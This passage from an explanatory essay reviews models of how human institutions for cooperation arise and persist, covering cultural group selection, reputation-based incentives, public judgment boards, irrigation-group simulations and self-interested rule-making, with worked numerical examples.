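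In the local version, the most successful agents defended their borders against other colours, shared their land with their own colour and monitored how their neighbours harvested. Selection between groups favoured each of these rules in more than 80 per cent of the intervals. Agents that attacked everyone soon died out, because fighting used up energy and often killed them.

This model comes closer to explaining where institutions come from than Bowles and colleagues' model does, because no rule binds a whole group automatically. But the simulation starts with ten clusters of agents, each with a colour, and with standard combinations of rules. Zandee and colleagues note that common property did best when agents were strongly clustered from the beginning. In an earlier model by Waring and others, on which they built, common property was not the most successful arrangement.

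The second-order problem is also mild here. Monitoring uses no energy, and an agent that shuts out a greedy neighbour protects its own land. Border defence is closer to second-order cooperation, because it uses energy and can benefit neighbours of the same colour.

People may still be able to manage a global resource even though the global runs collapsed, because the agents, unlike people, cannot foresee a shortage or negotiate about it. Zandee and colleagues cite the international protection of the ozone layer as a case where people did both. But the negotiators succeeded through agreement, and competition between groups would not have produced the same result.

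### Do real groups differ enough?

Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, make the broadest empirical case for this kind of explanation. They use the Price equation to work out how large a practice's benefit to the group must be, relative to the loss to the individual, for the practice to spread. If 1 per cent of the variance is between groups, the benefit must be more than 99 times the loss. At 10 per cent it must be more than 9 times, and at 25 per cent more than 3 times, as in the example of the two groups above.

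They then estimated this share from surveys of beliefs and behaviour among political, ethnic and religious groups, including whole nations. It was consistently above 1 per cent, and for some traits above 60 per cent. Cultural differences between neighbouring groups were about ten times as large as genetic ones, which is a good reason to expect competition to act more on customs than on genes. But many of the surveys asked about topics such as immigration or religious codes, and people's answers may reflect different circumstances rather than different learned norms. Groups differ enough for the process to work, but these figures are not evidence that it has produced any particular institution.

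Richerson and colleagues add that useful institutions can also spread when people move to more successful groups. Copying another group's institution is often hard, because outsiders rarely see how all the rules work together and nobody can try out an institution alone. The merchants of medieval Genoa, for example, long relied on personal reputation. As they grew richer, keeping track of everyone took too much time, so they eventually adopted a formal legal system modelled on the Church's canon law.

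Their most striking example of war comes from the Turkana, about a million herders in northern Kenya with no central authority. An average cattle raid against another ethnic group involves 315 men, most of whom are not close relatives, and such raids account for half of all deaths among Turkana men. Fighters punish cowards from their own local group. They also strongly disapprove of raids on other Turkana, even when their own territory would gain. This is good evidence that norms can sustain very costly cooperation among hundreds of people without a state. It is weaker evidence that the norms spread because groups with these norms defeated groups without them, since showing that would require knowing the losers' norms.

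### Smith's objections

Smith accepts that some groups have expanded at the expense of others because of their culture. He argues that the disagreement is partly about what "cultural group selection" means. Some researchers say people copy the majority even when it is against their interests. Others say groups punish anyone who breaks a norm, so almost any norm can last, and competition then picks out the useful ones. Others say only that competition keeps costly institutions going, and leave open what holds a group together. Smith finds the evidence for blind copying and for indiscriminate punishment weak.

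In experiments where people could see what others did in a social dilemma, they mostly copied those who earned the most. These were the most selfish players, so copying them often reduced cooperation. This is evidence against the idea that people follow the majority regardless of payoff. It is weaker evidence against Henrich and Boyd's model of punishment, in which people mainly copy success and conformity needs a weight of less than 1 per cent, because an experiment could easily miss an effect that small. Richerson and colleagues also report that people tend to follow the majority only when they cannot tell which behaviour has the higher payoff.

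Smith cites experiments designed to separate a general urge to punish norm-breakers from punishment that benefits the punisher. People punished selectively, in ways that encouraged others to treat the punisher better later. He also doubts that punishment stabilises harmful norms as readily as useful ones, because a survey of 60 cultures found that people everywhere considered much the same behaviour moral, such as helping kin and returning favours. Smith concedes that groups with worse norms may have disappeared. Richerson and colleagues offer some evidence of harmful norms from public goods games played in 16 societies. In some of these societies, players punished those who contributed a lot as well as those who contributed little, and cooperation stayed low.

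The two sides also disagree about how durable institutions are. Richerson and colleagues cite a study of 47 cultural traits in 277 African societies, where family and kinship traits closely followed language groups, as they would if people inherited them from their ancestors. Smith replies that food sharing shows little of this pattern and that foragers can change how they cooperate within a generation. Both findings may be right, since a marriage system may be harder to change than the way hunters divide a kill. But food sharing is the main institution in Bowles and colleagues' model, which depends on groups passing it on to their descendants.

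Smith's best argument is that institutions can change too quickly for competition between groups to explain. By one estimate, a custom needs at least 500 years to spread through conflict between groups. In the 1970s, fishers in the Turkish village of Alanya were taking too many fish. After about a decade of trial and error, they settled on new fishing rights that benefited everyone and made cheats easy to catch. They did not defeat a rival or copy a more successful neighbour. Smith concludes that people often design institutions in their own interest, an approach that Manvir Singh and others have developed.

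Alanya shows that a group can create an institution without competition, but it is a single village in a country that already had laws and courts. An institution that people design for themselves can still spread through competition. Smith describes how groundwater users in part of California worked out rules to limit pumping without any rivalry between groups. Surrounding districts later borrowed and adapted the rules, which Smith accepts could count as cultural group selection.

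## Reputation as the support for institutions

Competition between groups can preserve an institution even when the people who support it make a sacrifice. If they benefit personally from supporting it, that competition isn't necessary. One possible benefit is a better reputation, since neighbours who see someone pay into a fund or turn down a bribe may trust her more later. Reputation is a weak incentive in large societies, but it may be strong enough to sustain an institution, which can then create incentives that reputation alone could not.

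Lie-Panis and colleagues built a model of this idea. They call the result the *social leverage effect* because a weak incentive produces a stronger one. Their model addresses the circular problem more directly than the others discussed so far, since its institution depends on individuals who choose to contribute and the model includes no competition between groups.

### A hard problem and an easier one

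The main historical case is the forest detectives of rural Japan. Concern for reputation did little to stop villagers from taking too much firewood, because they were hard to catch. Corrupt detectives were easier to catch, and according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, a detective with a bad reputation could lose his job and social standing. Reputation could therefore protect the forest indirectly, by keeping the detectives honest.

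People elsewhere also gain respect by enforcing rules or settling disputes. Ostrom observed that someone who catches a rule-breaker gains prestige as a protector of the commons. Among the Tsimane of the Amazon, men who mediate more conflicts are more often named as cooperation partners. This fits the idea that mediating earns respect, though some of these men may have become mediators because people already respected them.

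### The trust game and the institution game

The model has two kinds of players. *Actors* take part in every round, while *choosers* take part in only one. In the *trust game*, a chooser meets an actor and decides whether to trust her. He might be a travelling merchant who can leave goods on credit with a local trader. Trusting her costs him *k* and brings her *r*. She can then either reciprocate or cheat. Reciprocating costs her *c*₁ and brings him *b*, which is more than *k*. He never returns, so he cannot reward or punish her himself.

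In each round an actor plays the trust game with probability *q*. Otherwise she plays the *institution game*, in which she either contributes *c*₂ or free rides. The institution uses the contributions to influence trust games between other people, so a contributor gains nothing from it directly. Her only reason to contribute is that future choosers may hear what she did.

Choosers learn what an actor did in the previous round with probability *p*₁ if she played the trust game and *p*₂ if she played the institution game. They never learn about earlier rounds. In the cooperative outcome, they trust actors they know to have reciprocated or contributed, and distrust those they know to have cheated or free-ridden. If they know nothing about an actor, they trust her only if unknown actors are worth trusting on average.

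The institution can fine cheats, reward actors who reciprocate, or make choosers more likely to hear about an actor's behaviour. Its *efficiency* is the value of the incentives it creates per unit it receives. A village might achieve high efficiency by paying one detective whom hundreds of people fear.

Actors differ in patience, which the model measures with a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. An actor with a discount factor of 0.9 values a token in the next round as much as 0.9 tokens now. Contributing and reciprocating both mean giving something up now to be trusted later, so patient actors are more likely to do both. A contribution can therefore earn trust, because it is evidence that the actor is patient and so more likely to reciprocate.

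### How patient actors have to be

Suppose first that there is no institution and that choosers distrust actors they know nothing about. Reciprocating costs an actor *c*₁ now. It benefits her only if someone observes it and she plays the trust game in the next round, which together have probability *p*₁*q*. A chooser will then trust her, which is worth *r* to an actor who is undecided between reciprocating and cheating. She therefore reciprocates if her discount factor is at least

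*c*₁ / (*p*₁*qr*)

Suppose *q* is 0.5, *r* is 2, *p*₁ is 0.25 and *c*₁ is 0.4. The threshold is then 0.4/0.25, or 1.6. No discount factor can exceed 1, so every actor cheats and no chooser trusts anyone.

Now add an institution that fines cheats *f* and raises the chance of observation in trust games from *p*₁ to *p*. The fine reduces both the gain from cheating and the value of being trusted to someone who means to cheat. The thresholds become

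- for reciprocating, (*c*₁ − *f*) / (*pq*(*r* − *f*))
- for contributing, *c*₂ / (*p*₂*q*(*r* − *f*))

Suppose a contribution is a third of the cost of reciprocating, or about 0.133, and choosers observe behaviour in the institution game three times as often, so that *p*₂ is 0.75. If nine actors in ten are willing to contribute, the institution receives 0.12 for each trust game, because the two games are equally common. With an efficiency of 3, this provides incentives worth 0.36. Half goes into a fine of 0.18, and the other half goes into monitoring. In the model, spending 0.4 on monitoring would raise the chance of observation by 100 percentage points, so spending 0.18 raises it by 45 points, from 0.25 to 0.70.

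The threshold for reciprocating is then 0.22/0.637, or about 0.35. The fine alone would have lowered it to 0.97, and the monitoring alone to 0.57. The table shows the effect of efficiency if nine actors in ten contribute.

| Efficiency | Fine | Chance of observation | Patience needed to reciprocate | Patience needed to contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | – | 0.25 | 1.60 (impossible) | – |
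| 1/3 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1.28 (impossible) | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

With an efficiency of 3, actors with patience between 0.20 and 0.35 contribute to the institution but cheat when a chooser trusts them. With an efficiency of 1/3, nobody reciprocates, so choosers have no reason to trust contributors and actors have no reason to contribute.

Cooperation requires more patience if choosers trust actors they know nothing about. A known cheat then suffers for only one round, because a chooser who distrusts her gives her no chance to act, so she enters the next round with no known record. In the example, the patience threshold for reciprocating rises from 1.6 to 2.0 without the institution and from 0.35 to 0.39 with it. The threshold for contributing rises to 0.21.

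But if there were no institution and everyone distrusted unknown actors, newcomers could never earn a reputation for reciprocating, because someone would have to trust them first. Contributing to an institution gives them another way to earn a reputation.

### When the institution works

Lie-Panis and colleagues computed the outcome for many combinations of patience and difficulty. They define difficulty as the least patience needed to reciprocate without an institution, 1.6 in the example. Without an institution, cooperation was impossible once difficulty reached 1. An institution with an efficiency of 1/3 made little difference. With an efficiency of 3, some populations still cooperated at difficulties above 3. Other ways of dividing the budget among fines, rewards and monitoring gave similar results.

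An efficient institution also needs a patient population. In these computations, with *c*₁ at 0.4, a chooser gives up 0.4 by trusting and receives 1 if the actor reciprocates, so he gains by trusting contributors only if at least 40 per cent of them reciprocate. If patience clusters around 0.5, the model's formulas imply that about nine actors in ten contribute and about two-thirds reciprocate, so choosers gain by trusting even actors they know nothing about. If it clusters around 0.2, roughly two-thirds would be patient enough to contribute in return for trust, but only about 22 per cent of these would reciprocate. Choosers would then ignore contributions, and actors would stop making them.

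Institutions are wasteful when reciprocating is easy and most people are patient, because reputation already produces nearly full cooperation and contributions to the institution add almost nothing. The loss in the computations was at most 1 per cent of the average payoff, partly because Lie-Panis and colleagues made contributing easier when the original dilemma was easier.

Lie-Panis and colleagues use patience to explain why institutions work better in some places than others. They interpret Putnam's Italian study as showing that people with strong social networks can expect more from future cooperation, so they have good reason to protect their reputations. People whose urgent needs are met can also be more patient. Lie-Panis and colleagues cite evidence that political leaders are more corrupt when their voters are poor, and that poorer people more often have to pay bribes. These findings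 have other possible explanations. Poor people may find it harder to complain about an official or replace him, and Lie-Panis and colleagues add that corruption itself can make a country poorer.

### Why the first contributors gain nothing

The social leverage effect mainly addresses the upkeep problem. Once many people contribute and choosers reward them with trust, each contributor has a personal reason to continue. But it is also stable for nobody to contribute, because choosers then have no contributions to pay attention to, and actors gain nothing by contributing while choosers pay no attention.

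In the worked example, a few enthusiastic founders could not escape this outcome. With an efficiency of 3, about 23 per cent of actors must contribute before the fine and monitoring are strong enough to make even the most patient actor reciprocate. Below that level, every contributor would still cheat, so choosers would be right not to trust contributors. Lie-Panis and colleagues compare stable outcomes and do not model how a population moves from one to another.

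An institution should be easier to found if the original dilemma is less severe. When the dilemma's difficulty is below 1, the most patient actors may already reciprocate without an institution. If some of them also began to contribute, choosers could learn that contributors are unusually trustworthy and start to reward them. The institution could then grow and make harder forms of cooperation possible. Lie-Panis and colleagues suggest that people gradually discovered more efficient institutions in this way, such as specialised monitors and the division of large societies into smaller units. This history is plausible, but they have not tested it.

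The model also leaves out most of the ways an official can misuse an institution. Actors in the model can refuse to contribute, but they cannot steal contributions, fine innocent people or sell protection, as some leaders in Muthukrishna's bribery experiment did. One could treat refusing a bribe as a kind of contribution, because the official gives up money to protect his reputation. The leverage effect would then depend on bribes being small and easy to detect. If a bribe in the example were worth 0.4 and were detected only a quarter of the time, staying honest would require a discount factor of about 1.76, which is impossible because a discount factor cannot exceed 1. The Japanese detectives are a persuasive case because their misconduct was easier to see than the villagers'.

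### Punishment by refusing to help

Reputation can also remove the burden of punishing. In *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, Panchanathan and Boyd (2004) link a collective project to the everyday help that neighbours give one another. Anyone who fails to contribute to the project falls into bad standing, and others stop helping him when he is in need.

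Suppose contributing to a flood wall leaves a household 12 tokens worse off, as in the four-player game. Suppose also that a household in good standing gains 2 tokens a month from exchanging help with its neighbours, and that these exchanges last ten months on average. A household that loses its good standing by not contributing saves 12 tokens but gives up an average of 20 from these exchanges.

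Withholding help has an advantage over fines and peer punishment, because a neighbour who refuses to help saves the effort of helping. As long as her refusal does not damage her own standing, she gains nothing by leaving the punishment to others. The usual second-order free riders, who cooperate but do not punish, would therefore be worse off than punishers.

*Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, a reply to the paper, points to a different kind of free rider, who receives help but never gives it. Such people would spread unless neighbours treated an unjustified refusal to help as an offence too. To tell which refusals are justified, people need to know who contributed to the wall.

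Panchanathan and Boyd's solution does not explain how people begin to make everyday help depend on contributing to the collective project. They found that this practice cannot spread from a few people through a population that already exchanges help but ignores the project when deciding whom to help. The first person to adopt it contributes to the wall and then refuses to help neighbours who did not, even though everyone else considers them respectable. The others think she is mean, so she loses their help as well.

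### Agreeing on who has a good reputation

Even an established reputation system can fail if people disagree about one another. Under the norm called *Stern Judging*, people earn a good reputation by helping those in good standing and refusing to help those in bad standing, and a bad one by doing the opposite. If each person relies on private observations, some will see a justified refusal as an offence and respond with refusals of their own, which creates further disagreement. In the standard model, half the population ends up thinking badly of any given person, however she behaves. Helping then brings no advantage, so cooperation collapses.

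A public body can prevent this by watching people's behaviour and announcing a single verdict on each person, as a credit bureau does. But people may prefer their own judgement. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) models whether trust in such a body can spread by imitation.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues simulated 50 people who helped only those they privately considered good. Being helped gave a person five times what the helper gave up, and people occasionally made mistakes in acting and observing. One person then began to follow the judgements of a board of observers instead of her own. A *strict* board calls someone good only if all or most of its members do, while a *tolerant* one requires fewer favourable opinions. The researchers ran the simulation 2,500 times for each type of board and counted how often everyone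 ended up following it. If following the board made no difference to people's success, this would happen by chance in one run out of 50.

They compared four norms. All four approve of helping a person in good standing and condemn refusing to help one, but they differ in how they judge actions toward a person in bad standing. The results also depend on *empathy*, which here means judging someone's action by what she believed about the person she was dealing with.

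| Norm | Helping a person in bad standing | Refusing to help a person in bad standing | When trust in the board tends to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | The board is strict |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | The board is large but not extremely strict, and people have little empathy |
| Scoring | Good | Bad | The board is tolerant and has more than one member |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | The board is tolerant, and people have a lot of empathy |

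Under Stern Judging, trust in a strict board starts to spread because the board gives people a reason not to help, which saves them the cost of helping. While people still disagree about one another, the board calls most of them bad, so its first follower helps almost nobody. About half the population still thinks well of her, as it would whatever she did, so she does well and others copy her. As more people follow the board, they agree more often, reputations improve, and cooperation becomes common.

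Once everyone follows a board that suits their norm, someone who returns to her private judgement does worse. She sometimes refuses to help a person whom the board considers good, and the others then refuse to help her. Trust in the board is therefore stable even if no one is loyal to the institution.

Populations with more empathy were often slower to adopt a board, because they already agreed well enough to cooperate. Trust in the board was less likely to take over when many people defected unconditionally. In every case the board already existed, and Radzvilavicius and colleagues leave open who would set it up. It used the population's own norm, and consulting it did not reduce its followers' payoffs.

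### Paying the judges

Watching people and announcing verdicts takes work, so someone has to pay for it. Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, calculated how much people would be willing to pay and how they could keep the officials honest. Their institution only announces reputations and cannot fine or reward anyone.

Suppose helping costs 1 token and brings the recipient 5, everyone follows Stern Judging, and a single official errs in 2 per cent of assessments. People who follow the norm have a good reputation 98 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for people who never help. Each person who follows the norm gains an average of 3.92 tokens a round, which is 98 per cent of the 4-token net gain from each act of helping. Without the institution, everyone would defect and gain nothing, so she is better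 off with it as long as the tax for it is below 3.92 tokens.

This is the most that the institution is worth to her, but she would do better if others paid and she did not. The official can deter tax evasion by auditing people and giving evaders a bad reputation. The rest of the population then refuses to help them, which again saves the punishers effort. Evaders who otherwise cooperate cannot spread if the chance of catching them is greater than the tax divided by its maximum. If the tax is about 0.78 tokens, a fifth of the maximum, catching slightly more than one evader in five each round is enough.

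The official may also sell good reputations. In a town of 1,000 people, a tax of 0.78 tokens gives one official an income of 784 tokens a round. If she loses that income whenever an audit shows that she took a bribe, she will demand a bribe large enough to cover the risk. With a 1 per cent chance of detection, the bribe must be at least 7.84 tokens. No defector would pay this, because a perfect reputation brings him only 5. With a 0.1 per cent chance, a bribe of 0.78 is enough. A defector who pays it and evades the tax keeps 4.22 tokens, while an honest taxpayer keeps 3.14, so bribery spreads.

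In this example, audits have to catch a corrupt official more than once in about 420 rounds. If the town cuts the tax to a twentieth of the maximum, the official has less to lose, and audits have to catch her more than once in about 150 rounds. Higher taxes can therefore protect cooperation in this model by making officials more expensive to bribe. They have the opposite effect when audits are rare and evaders offer bribes only after the official has caught them.

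Kessinger and Plotkin take the audits for granted and leave the question of how the institution is founded to political science. A town that wanted such an institution would still have to agree on its first official and find an auditor who could not be bribed. Kessinger and Plotkin also expect small societies to value the institution less, because gossip may already give their members enough agreement to cooperate.

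## Rules made by self-interested people

Kessinger and Plotkin's taxpayers gain from having a judge, but somebody has to set up the court first. Several researchers argue that self-interest can explain this step too. A farmer who would benefit from a water rule has a reason to argue for it, even if she doesn't care about her neighbours. Bates objected that such benefits explain only why people want an institution. These researchers have therefore tried to model how people make rules and what they gain from making them.

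### Political and economic games

Many of these models build on the work of the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who distinguished two levels of interaction. As Powers explains in *The institutional approach for modeling the evolution of human societies*, people earn their living in an *economic game*, for example by drawing water from a shared canal. They settle its rules in a *political game*, by bargaining, voting or deferring to a chief.

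For the four players with a common pot, the political game might be a meeting where each player names a fine and the group adopts the average. If they name 0, 10, 20 and 30 tokens, the fine is 15. Any fine above 12 makes contributing the best choice, so all four contribute, including the player who wanted no fine.

The political game also needs rules, such as who may attend and how votes count. In Hurwicz's scheme, these come from an earlier "constitutional game", whose own rules may come from another game before it. Powers argues that the series must end somewhere, because there are some facts nobody can change, such as the laws of physics. This avoids an infinite regress, but physics does not determine who calls the first meeting or why anyone accepts its decision.

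### An irrigation group that pays for its own enforcement

Powers and Lehmann (2013), in *The co-evolution of social institutions, demography, and large-scale human cooperation*, simulated people living on 50 patches of land, each able to support about 20 people at first. Everyone inherits two traits from a parent, with occasional random changes. The first is whether they farm alone (asocial people), join an irrigation group and contribute to it (cooperators), or join but contribute nothing (defectors). The second is how they prefer the group to divide its public good between canal building and enforcement.

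Each generation goes through the same steps:

1. The members of each group negotiate, and the group adopts the average of their preferences. Negotiating lowers each member's growth rate, which determines how many children she can have, from 2 to 1.9.
2. Each cooperator gives up another 0.1 to produce 0.9 units of public good.
3. The group spends the enforcement share on monitoring and penalties, which fall equally on all defectors.
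4. The rest goes into irrigation, which lets the land support more members.
5. People have children, and some of the children move to other patches and take their preferences with them.

Suppose a group spends 15 per cent on enforcement, so that each cooperator pays for 0.135 units of penalties. If there are as many defectors as cooperators, each defector saves 0.1 by not contributing but loses 0.135 in penalties. Defectors do worse as long as cooperators make up more than about 43 per cent of the group. If the group spends only 2 per cent on enforcement, this threshold rises to about 85 per cent.

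Irrigation and group size then reinforce each other. With 85 per cent of the public good going into canals, 20 cooperators raise the capacity of their land from 20 people to about 52. More children survive and build more canals, and 100 cooperators raise the capacity to about 151. Growth levels off at about 200, as it did in the main simulations. When Powers and Lehmann set the limit on what irrigation could achieve ten times higher, groups grew from 20 people to 1,000.

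Most groups ended up devoting between 10 and 20 per cent to enforcement, although no individual had calculated that this was best. In a simulation with a single group, everyone lived under the same rule, so people who preferred a good rule had no more children than those who preferred a bad one, and preferences drifted at random. Enforcement eventually became too weak, and defectors replaced cooperators. Asocial people, who lose no time to meetings, then replaced the defectors. In a simulation with 50 patches, groups with better rules grew larger and sent out more migrants, who spread their preferences. The model therefore still relies on competition between groups, though not on war.

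The first cooperators also need luck. According to the model's formulas, a lone cooperator in a patch of 20 has about 0.9 children on average, while her asocial neighbours have 1 each. If the group puts half of its public good into irrigation, cooperators do better than asocial people only once there are about 12 cooperators. A small group is much more likely than a large one to pass this threshold by chance.

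Family ties also help, because most children stay where they were born, so cooperators often benefit their own relatives. When Powers and Lehmann removed this advantage by scattering children at random, cooperators reliably took over only if patches started with fewer than 17 people. In this model, direct personal gain can therefore be enough to found an institution, but only in a very small group.

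Powers and Lehmann checked for second-order free riding. In one version of their model, members could skip the negotiations if they gave up their say in the rules. A small fraction still took part, which was enough to keep the institution going. In another version, people could contribute to irrigation without contributing to enforcement, and institutions still spread under a wide range of conditions.

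### When a group votes too little for enforcement

A whole group can also neglect enforcement. In a later version of the model, Powers gave every member a direct share of whatever the group spent on production. Members came to prefer spending more and more on production, until enforcement ran out of funds and cooperation collapsed. He calls this the "tragedy of the political game". Punishment has no visible benefit while everyone cooperates, so a group that moves its funding to production, which benefits everyone immediately, does better until defectors appear.

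Members in this model could also reward cooperators instead of punishing defectors. They preferred rewards even when cooperation was common and punishment would have used fewer resources, because cooperators receive rewards whether or not anyone defects.

The collapse did not happen when production had diminishing returns, which was the case in the original irrigation model. Once a canal system is nearly complete, another day's digging adds little, so members lose less by paying for guards. Powers argues that all public goods eventually have diminishing returns and that the tragedy should therefore be uncommon. This is less reassuring for a new irrigation system, where each extra canal still brings a large return.

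### Selfish players who choose their own game

Rules can also change while the same few people keep playing. Frey and Atkisson (2020), in *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win–win outcomes*, studied all 144 games in which two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). After playing one game, the players move to a neighbouring game, where the only difference is that two adjacent ranks, such as 3 and 4, are swapped for one player.

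The table shows one path that Frey and Atkisson describe, from the Prisoner's Dilemma to a game in which both players get their best outcome. The first number in each pair is the first player's ranking of that outcome.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the first cooperates | Only the second cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| After swapping the first player's 3 and 4 | 4, 3 | 1, 4 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
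| After swapping the second player's 3 and 4 | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| After swapping the first player's 1 and 2 | 4, 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

The third game is an Assurance game. In the last game, the first player does better by cooperating whatever the second does, so the second can safely cooperate too.

Frey and Atkisson made the players entirely selfish. Whoever earns more in the first game chooses every later one. She looks for a game with a single predictable equilibrium that gives her a 4, whatever the other player gets. Of the 144 games, 54 meet this description. Half of these are win–win games, in which one outcome is best for both players, compared with a quarter of all games. Selfish choices can favor win–win games because an outcome is an equilibrium only if the other player has no reason to depart from it, so it is unlikely to be very bad for her.

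But the result is an average over all games, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is less promising. The first player can get her best payoff, a 4, in one step by swapping the second player's 1 and 2. Mutual defection then becomes the worst outcome for the second player, who cooperates and gets a 2 while the first defects. Under the model's rules, a selfish player who starts in a Prisoner's Dilemma would choose this exploitative game over the longer path in the table.

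Fairness also declines as groups grow. Win–win games make up 1 in 64 three-player games and fewer than one in a billion six-player games. In larger groups, the chosen games tend to suit only the player who chooses them.

### Why larger groups turn to leaders

Reaching agreement takes time, and it takes longer in a large group. Powers, Perret and Currie (2023), in *Playing the political game*, added this delay to the irrigation model by simulating the discussion. In each round, one member speaks to up to 30 others, who move their opinions towards hers. The discussion ends when opinions are close enough, and each round lowers every member's growth rate by 0.01. After 90 rounds, a cooperator can no longer have enough children to replace herself, however much land is available.

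People in this version also inherit a level of influence. Influential people speak more often and change their listeners' opinions more. Groups with a few influential leaders agreed faster and grew larger, so hierarchy spread. On average, 91 per cent of people cooperated and the land's capacity rose to 147. When everyone had the same fixed influence, only 14 per cent cooperated and capacity stayed at 28.

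This comparison exaggerates how badly equals would do. In the simulation, a listener's opinion moves towards the speaker's by a fraction equal to the difference in their influence, with a minimum of 1 per cent. Equals therefore move only 1 per cent of the way towards each other in each round, and a small group needs about 70 rounds to halve its disagreement. Real equals can persuade one another with a good argument, or take a vote. The simulation shows that hierarchy can save time, but it does not rule out large groups of equals governing themselves.

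Leaders also had drawbacks. The rules moved towards the leaders' preferences, and when agreement required opinions to be very close, followers had almost no influence on the outcome. In that case, migrants from successful groups could no longer improve the rules of the groups they joined, and many groups spent too little on enforcement to sustain cooperation.

Larger societies tend to have more complex organisation. *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies* (Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues, 2026) reports support for this in data on hundreds of polities from roughly the past 12,000 years. The researchers predicted that complexity would rise with the sixth root of population, so a polity would need 64 times as many people to be twice as complex. The link between size and complexity fits the idea that size creates a need for hierarchy, but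 leaders who conquer their neighbours would produce a similar pattern.

### Enforcement for profit

A leader may also enforce the rules for personal gain. *Mathematical Models of the Evolution of Institutions* (Gavrilets and Currie, 2023) reviews several models of this kind. In one by Paul Hooper and colleagues, people can choose between groups without a leader and groups whose leader collects a tax in return for punishing free riders.

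Suppose monitoring the four players costs 16 tokens. Each player gains 12 tokens when everyone contributes to the pot rather than no one, so no player would pay for monitoring on their own. A leader who charges each player 5 tokens collects 20 and keeps 4 after paying for monitoring, and each player still ends up with 27 tokens instead of 20. Such a leader is worthwhile when monitoring costs more than the 12 tokens one player gains but less than the 48 all four gain together. Hooper and colleagues reached the same general conclusion.

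As in the theories of the firm and the state, the person in charge has a private reason to enforce the rules, and also a reason to improve them. In a model by Gavrilets and Mahendra Duwal Shrestha, leaders either copied more successful leaders or tried to predict how their followers would respond to a change. Prediction was at least as effective as copying, and often more so.

But someone has to make the players pay the tax, and something has to keep it low. In Hooper's model, people can leave a greedy leader. If they could not leave, the leader could charge them nearly 12 tokens each and still leave them no worse off than they were without him. With enough force, he could take more. Other models in the review start with a leader already in place.

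### Who benefits from the rules

Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, offer a broader theory called *self-interested enforcement*. They assume that people can tell how others' behaviour affects them, want others to behave in ways that benefit them, and use rewards, punishment or deception to get others to do so. Because some people have more power to do this than others, the theory implies that rules will favour the powerful, but will also benefit everyone else to the extent that their interests overlap with those of the powerful.

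One of their examples is the labour tax in the Andes. Under the Incas, communities owed the government labour, which enriched the king and priests but also supported cities and a postal service. The Spanish kept the institution but required communities to send a seventh of their men to the silver and mercury mines. Both sets of rulers served themselves, but the Spanish had less interest in whether the local population prospered.

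When people have similar power, they should agree on rules that benefit them all. During the California Gold Rush, miners had no working criminal justice system, so they voted on rules to protect property and safety, and punished offenders together. Pirates, who owned their ships jointly, had more democratic rules than merchant crews, whose captains could legally use force.

Singh and colleagues support most of their predictions with examples like these, which show that the process happens but not how often. It is also easy, after the fact, to find someone who benefits from almost any rule. Comparisons across many societies are stronger evidence. They cite a study of 19 Polynesian societies in which chiefs with more power to coerce had rules that gave them more of the food and left commoners without property rights. But the rules may have created some of the chiefs' power.

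Singh and colleagues accept that competition between groups can then spread such rules. They also expect equals to enforce rules more successfully in cohesive groups, where people depend on one another and expect to go on doing so. Cohesion in this sense requires common interests, but not loyalty or a shared identity. Self-interested rule-making therefore works best among people who already have lasting ties.

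Powerful groups can also gain more power through the rules they make. In the model in *The dynamics of cooperation, power, and inequality in a group-structured society* (Tverskoi, Senthilnathan and Gavrilets, 2021), groups divide joint output according to their power, then use their shares to compete for power. Suppose one of two groups has 60 per cent of the power and gets 60 per cent of the resources. If only resources count in the contest, its power stays at 60 per cent. If existing power counts just as much, its share of power rises to 69 per cent after one round and 84 per cent after two. Tverskoi and colleagues found that limiting this advantage encouraged cooperation between groups and reduced inequality. They list the rule of law and democratic institutions as examples of such limits, so in this model self-interested rule-making needs good institutions to keep it from becoming exploitation.

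### Obedience, bargaining and membership

The models make different assumptions about how people reach and carry out decisions.

| Model | How the group chooses a rule | Why people obey | Who belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers and Lehmann | It averages members' preferences | Penalties follow automatically | Anyone on the patch who joins |
| Frey and Atkisson | One player chooses | Her choice changes everyone's payoffs at once | The same players throughout |
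| Powers and colleagues | Members talk until they nearly agree | Penalties follow automatically | Anyone on the patch who joins |
| Hooper and colleagues | The leader sets the tax | The leader punishes free riders | People choose a group |

In the irrigation models, a defector attends the meeting, helps to set the penalty and then suffers it. She cannot retaliate against the monitors or bribe them. Powers and Lehmann justify this assumption by pointing to villages like those with the forest detectives, where monitors could demand money and sake from anyone they caught. Such rewards explain why a monitor does the job, but not why an offender hands over the money or sake. In the villages, an offender also faced other people who supported the monitor.

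The bargaining is also unusually simple, because members disagree about a single number that affects all contributors in the same way. They never have to decide whose field gets water first or who digs the hardest stretch of canal, the kinds of unequal outcome that Bates expected people to fight over. *Contracting and the Commons* describes how the economist Gary Libecap treats negotiation over property rights as itself a collective action problem. Powers and Lehmann allowed negotiations to fail when preferences were too far apart, and institutions could still spread, but members had nothing to gain by holding out for a better deal.

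In a model by Currie and colleagues, members vote on the size of a fine. Gavrilets and Currie acknowledge that the ability to vote is itself an institution, and that the model does not cover how it arose.

Membership is easier to settle in some cases than others. In the irrigation models, asocial people cannot use the canals, so nobody benefits without joining. But anyone with a well can keep pumping groundwater without joining.

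### Groundwater near Los Angeles

Ostrom studied how water users around Los Angeles dealt with this problem in the mid-twentieth century. The region is dry, and its underground basins supplied water and stored it for periods of high demand. Overpumping lowered the water table, and near the coast it could let in seawater and ruin a basin. According to SuperSummary's *Chapter 4 Summary*, a study guide to Ostrom's book, because laws on water rights conflicted, pumping had no clear limits.

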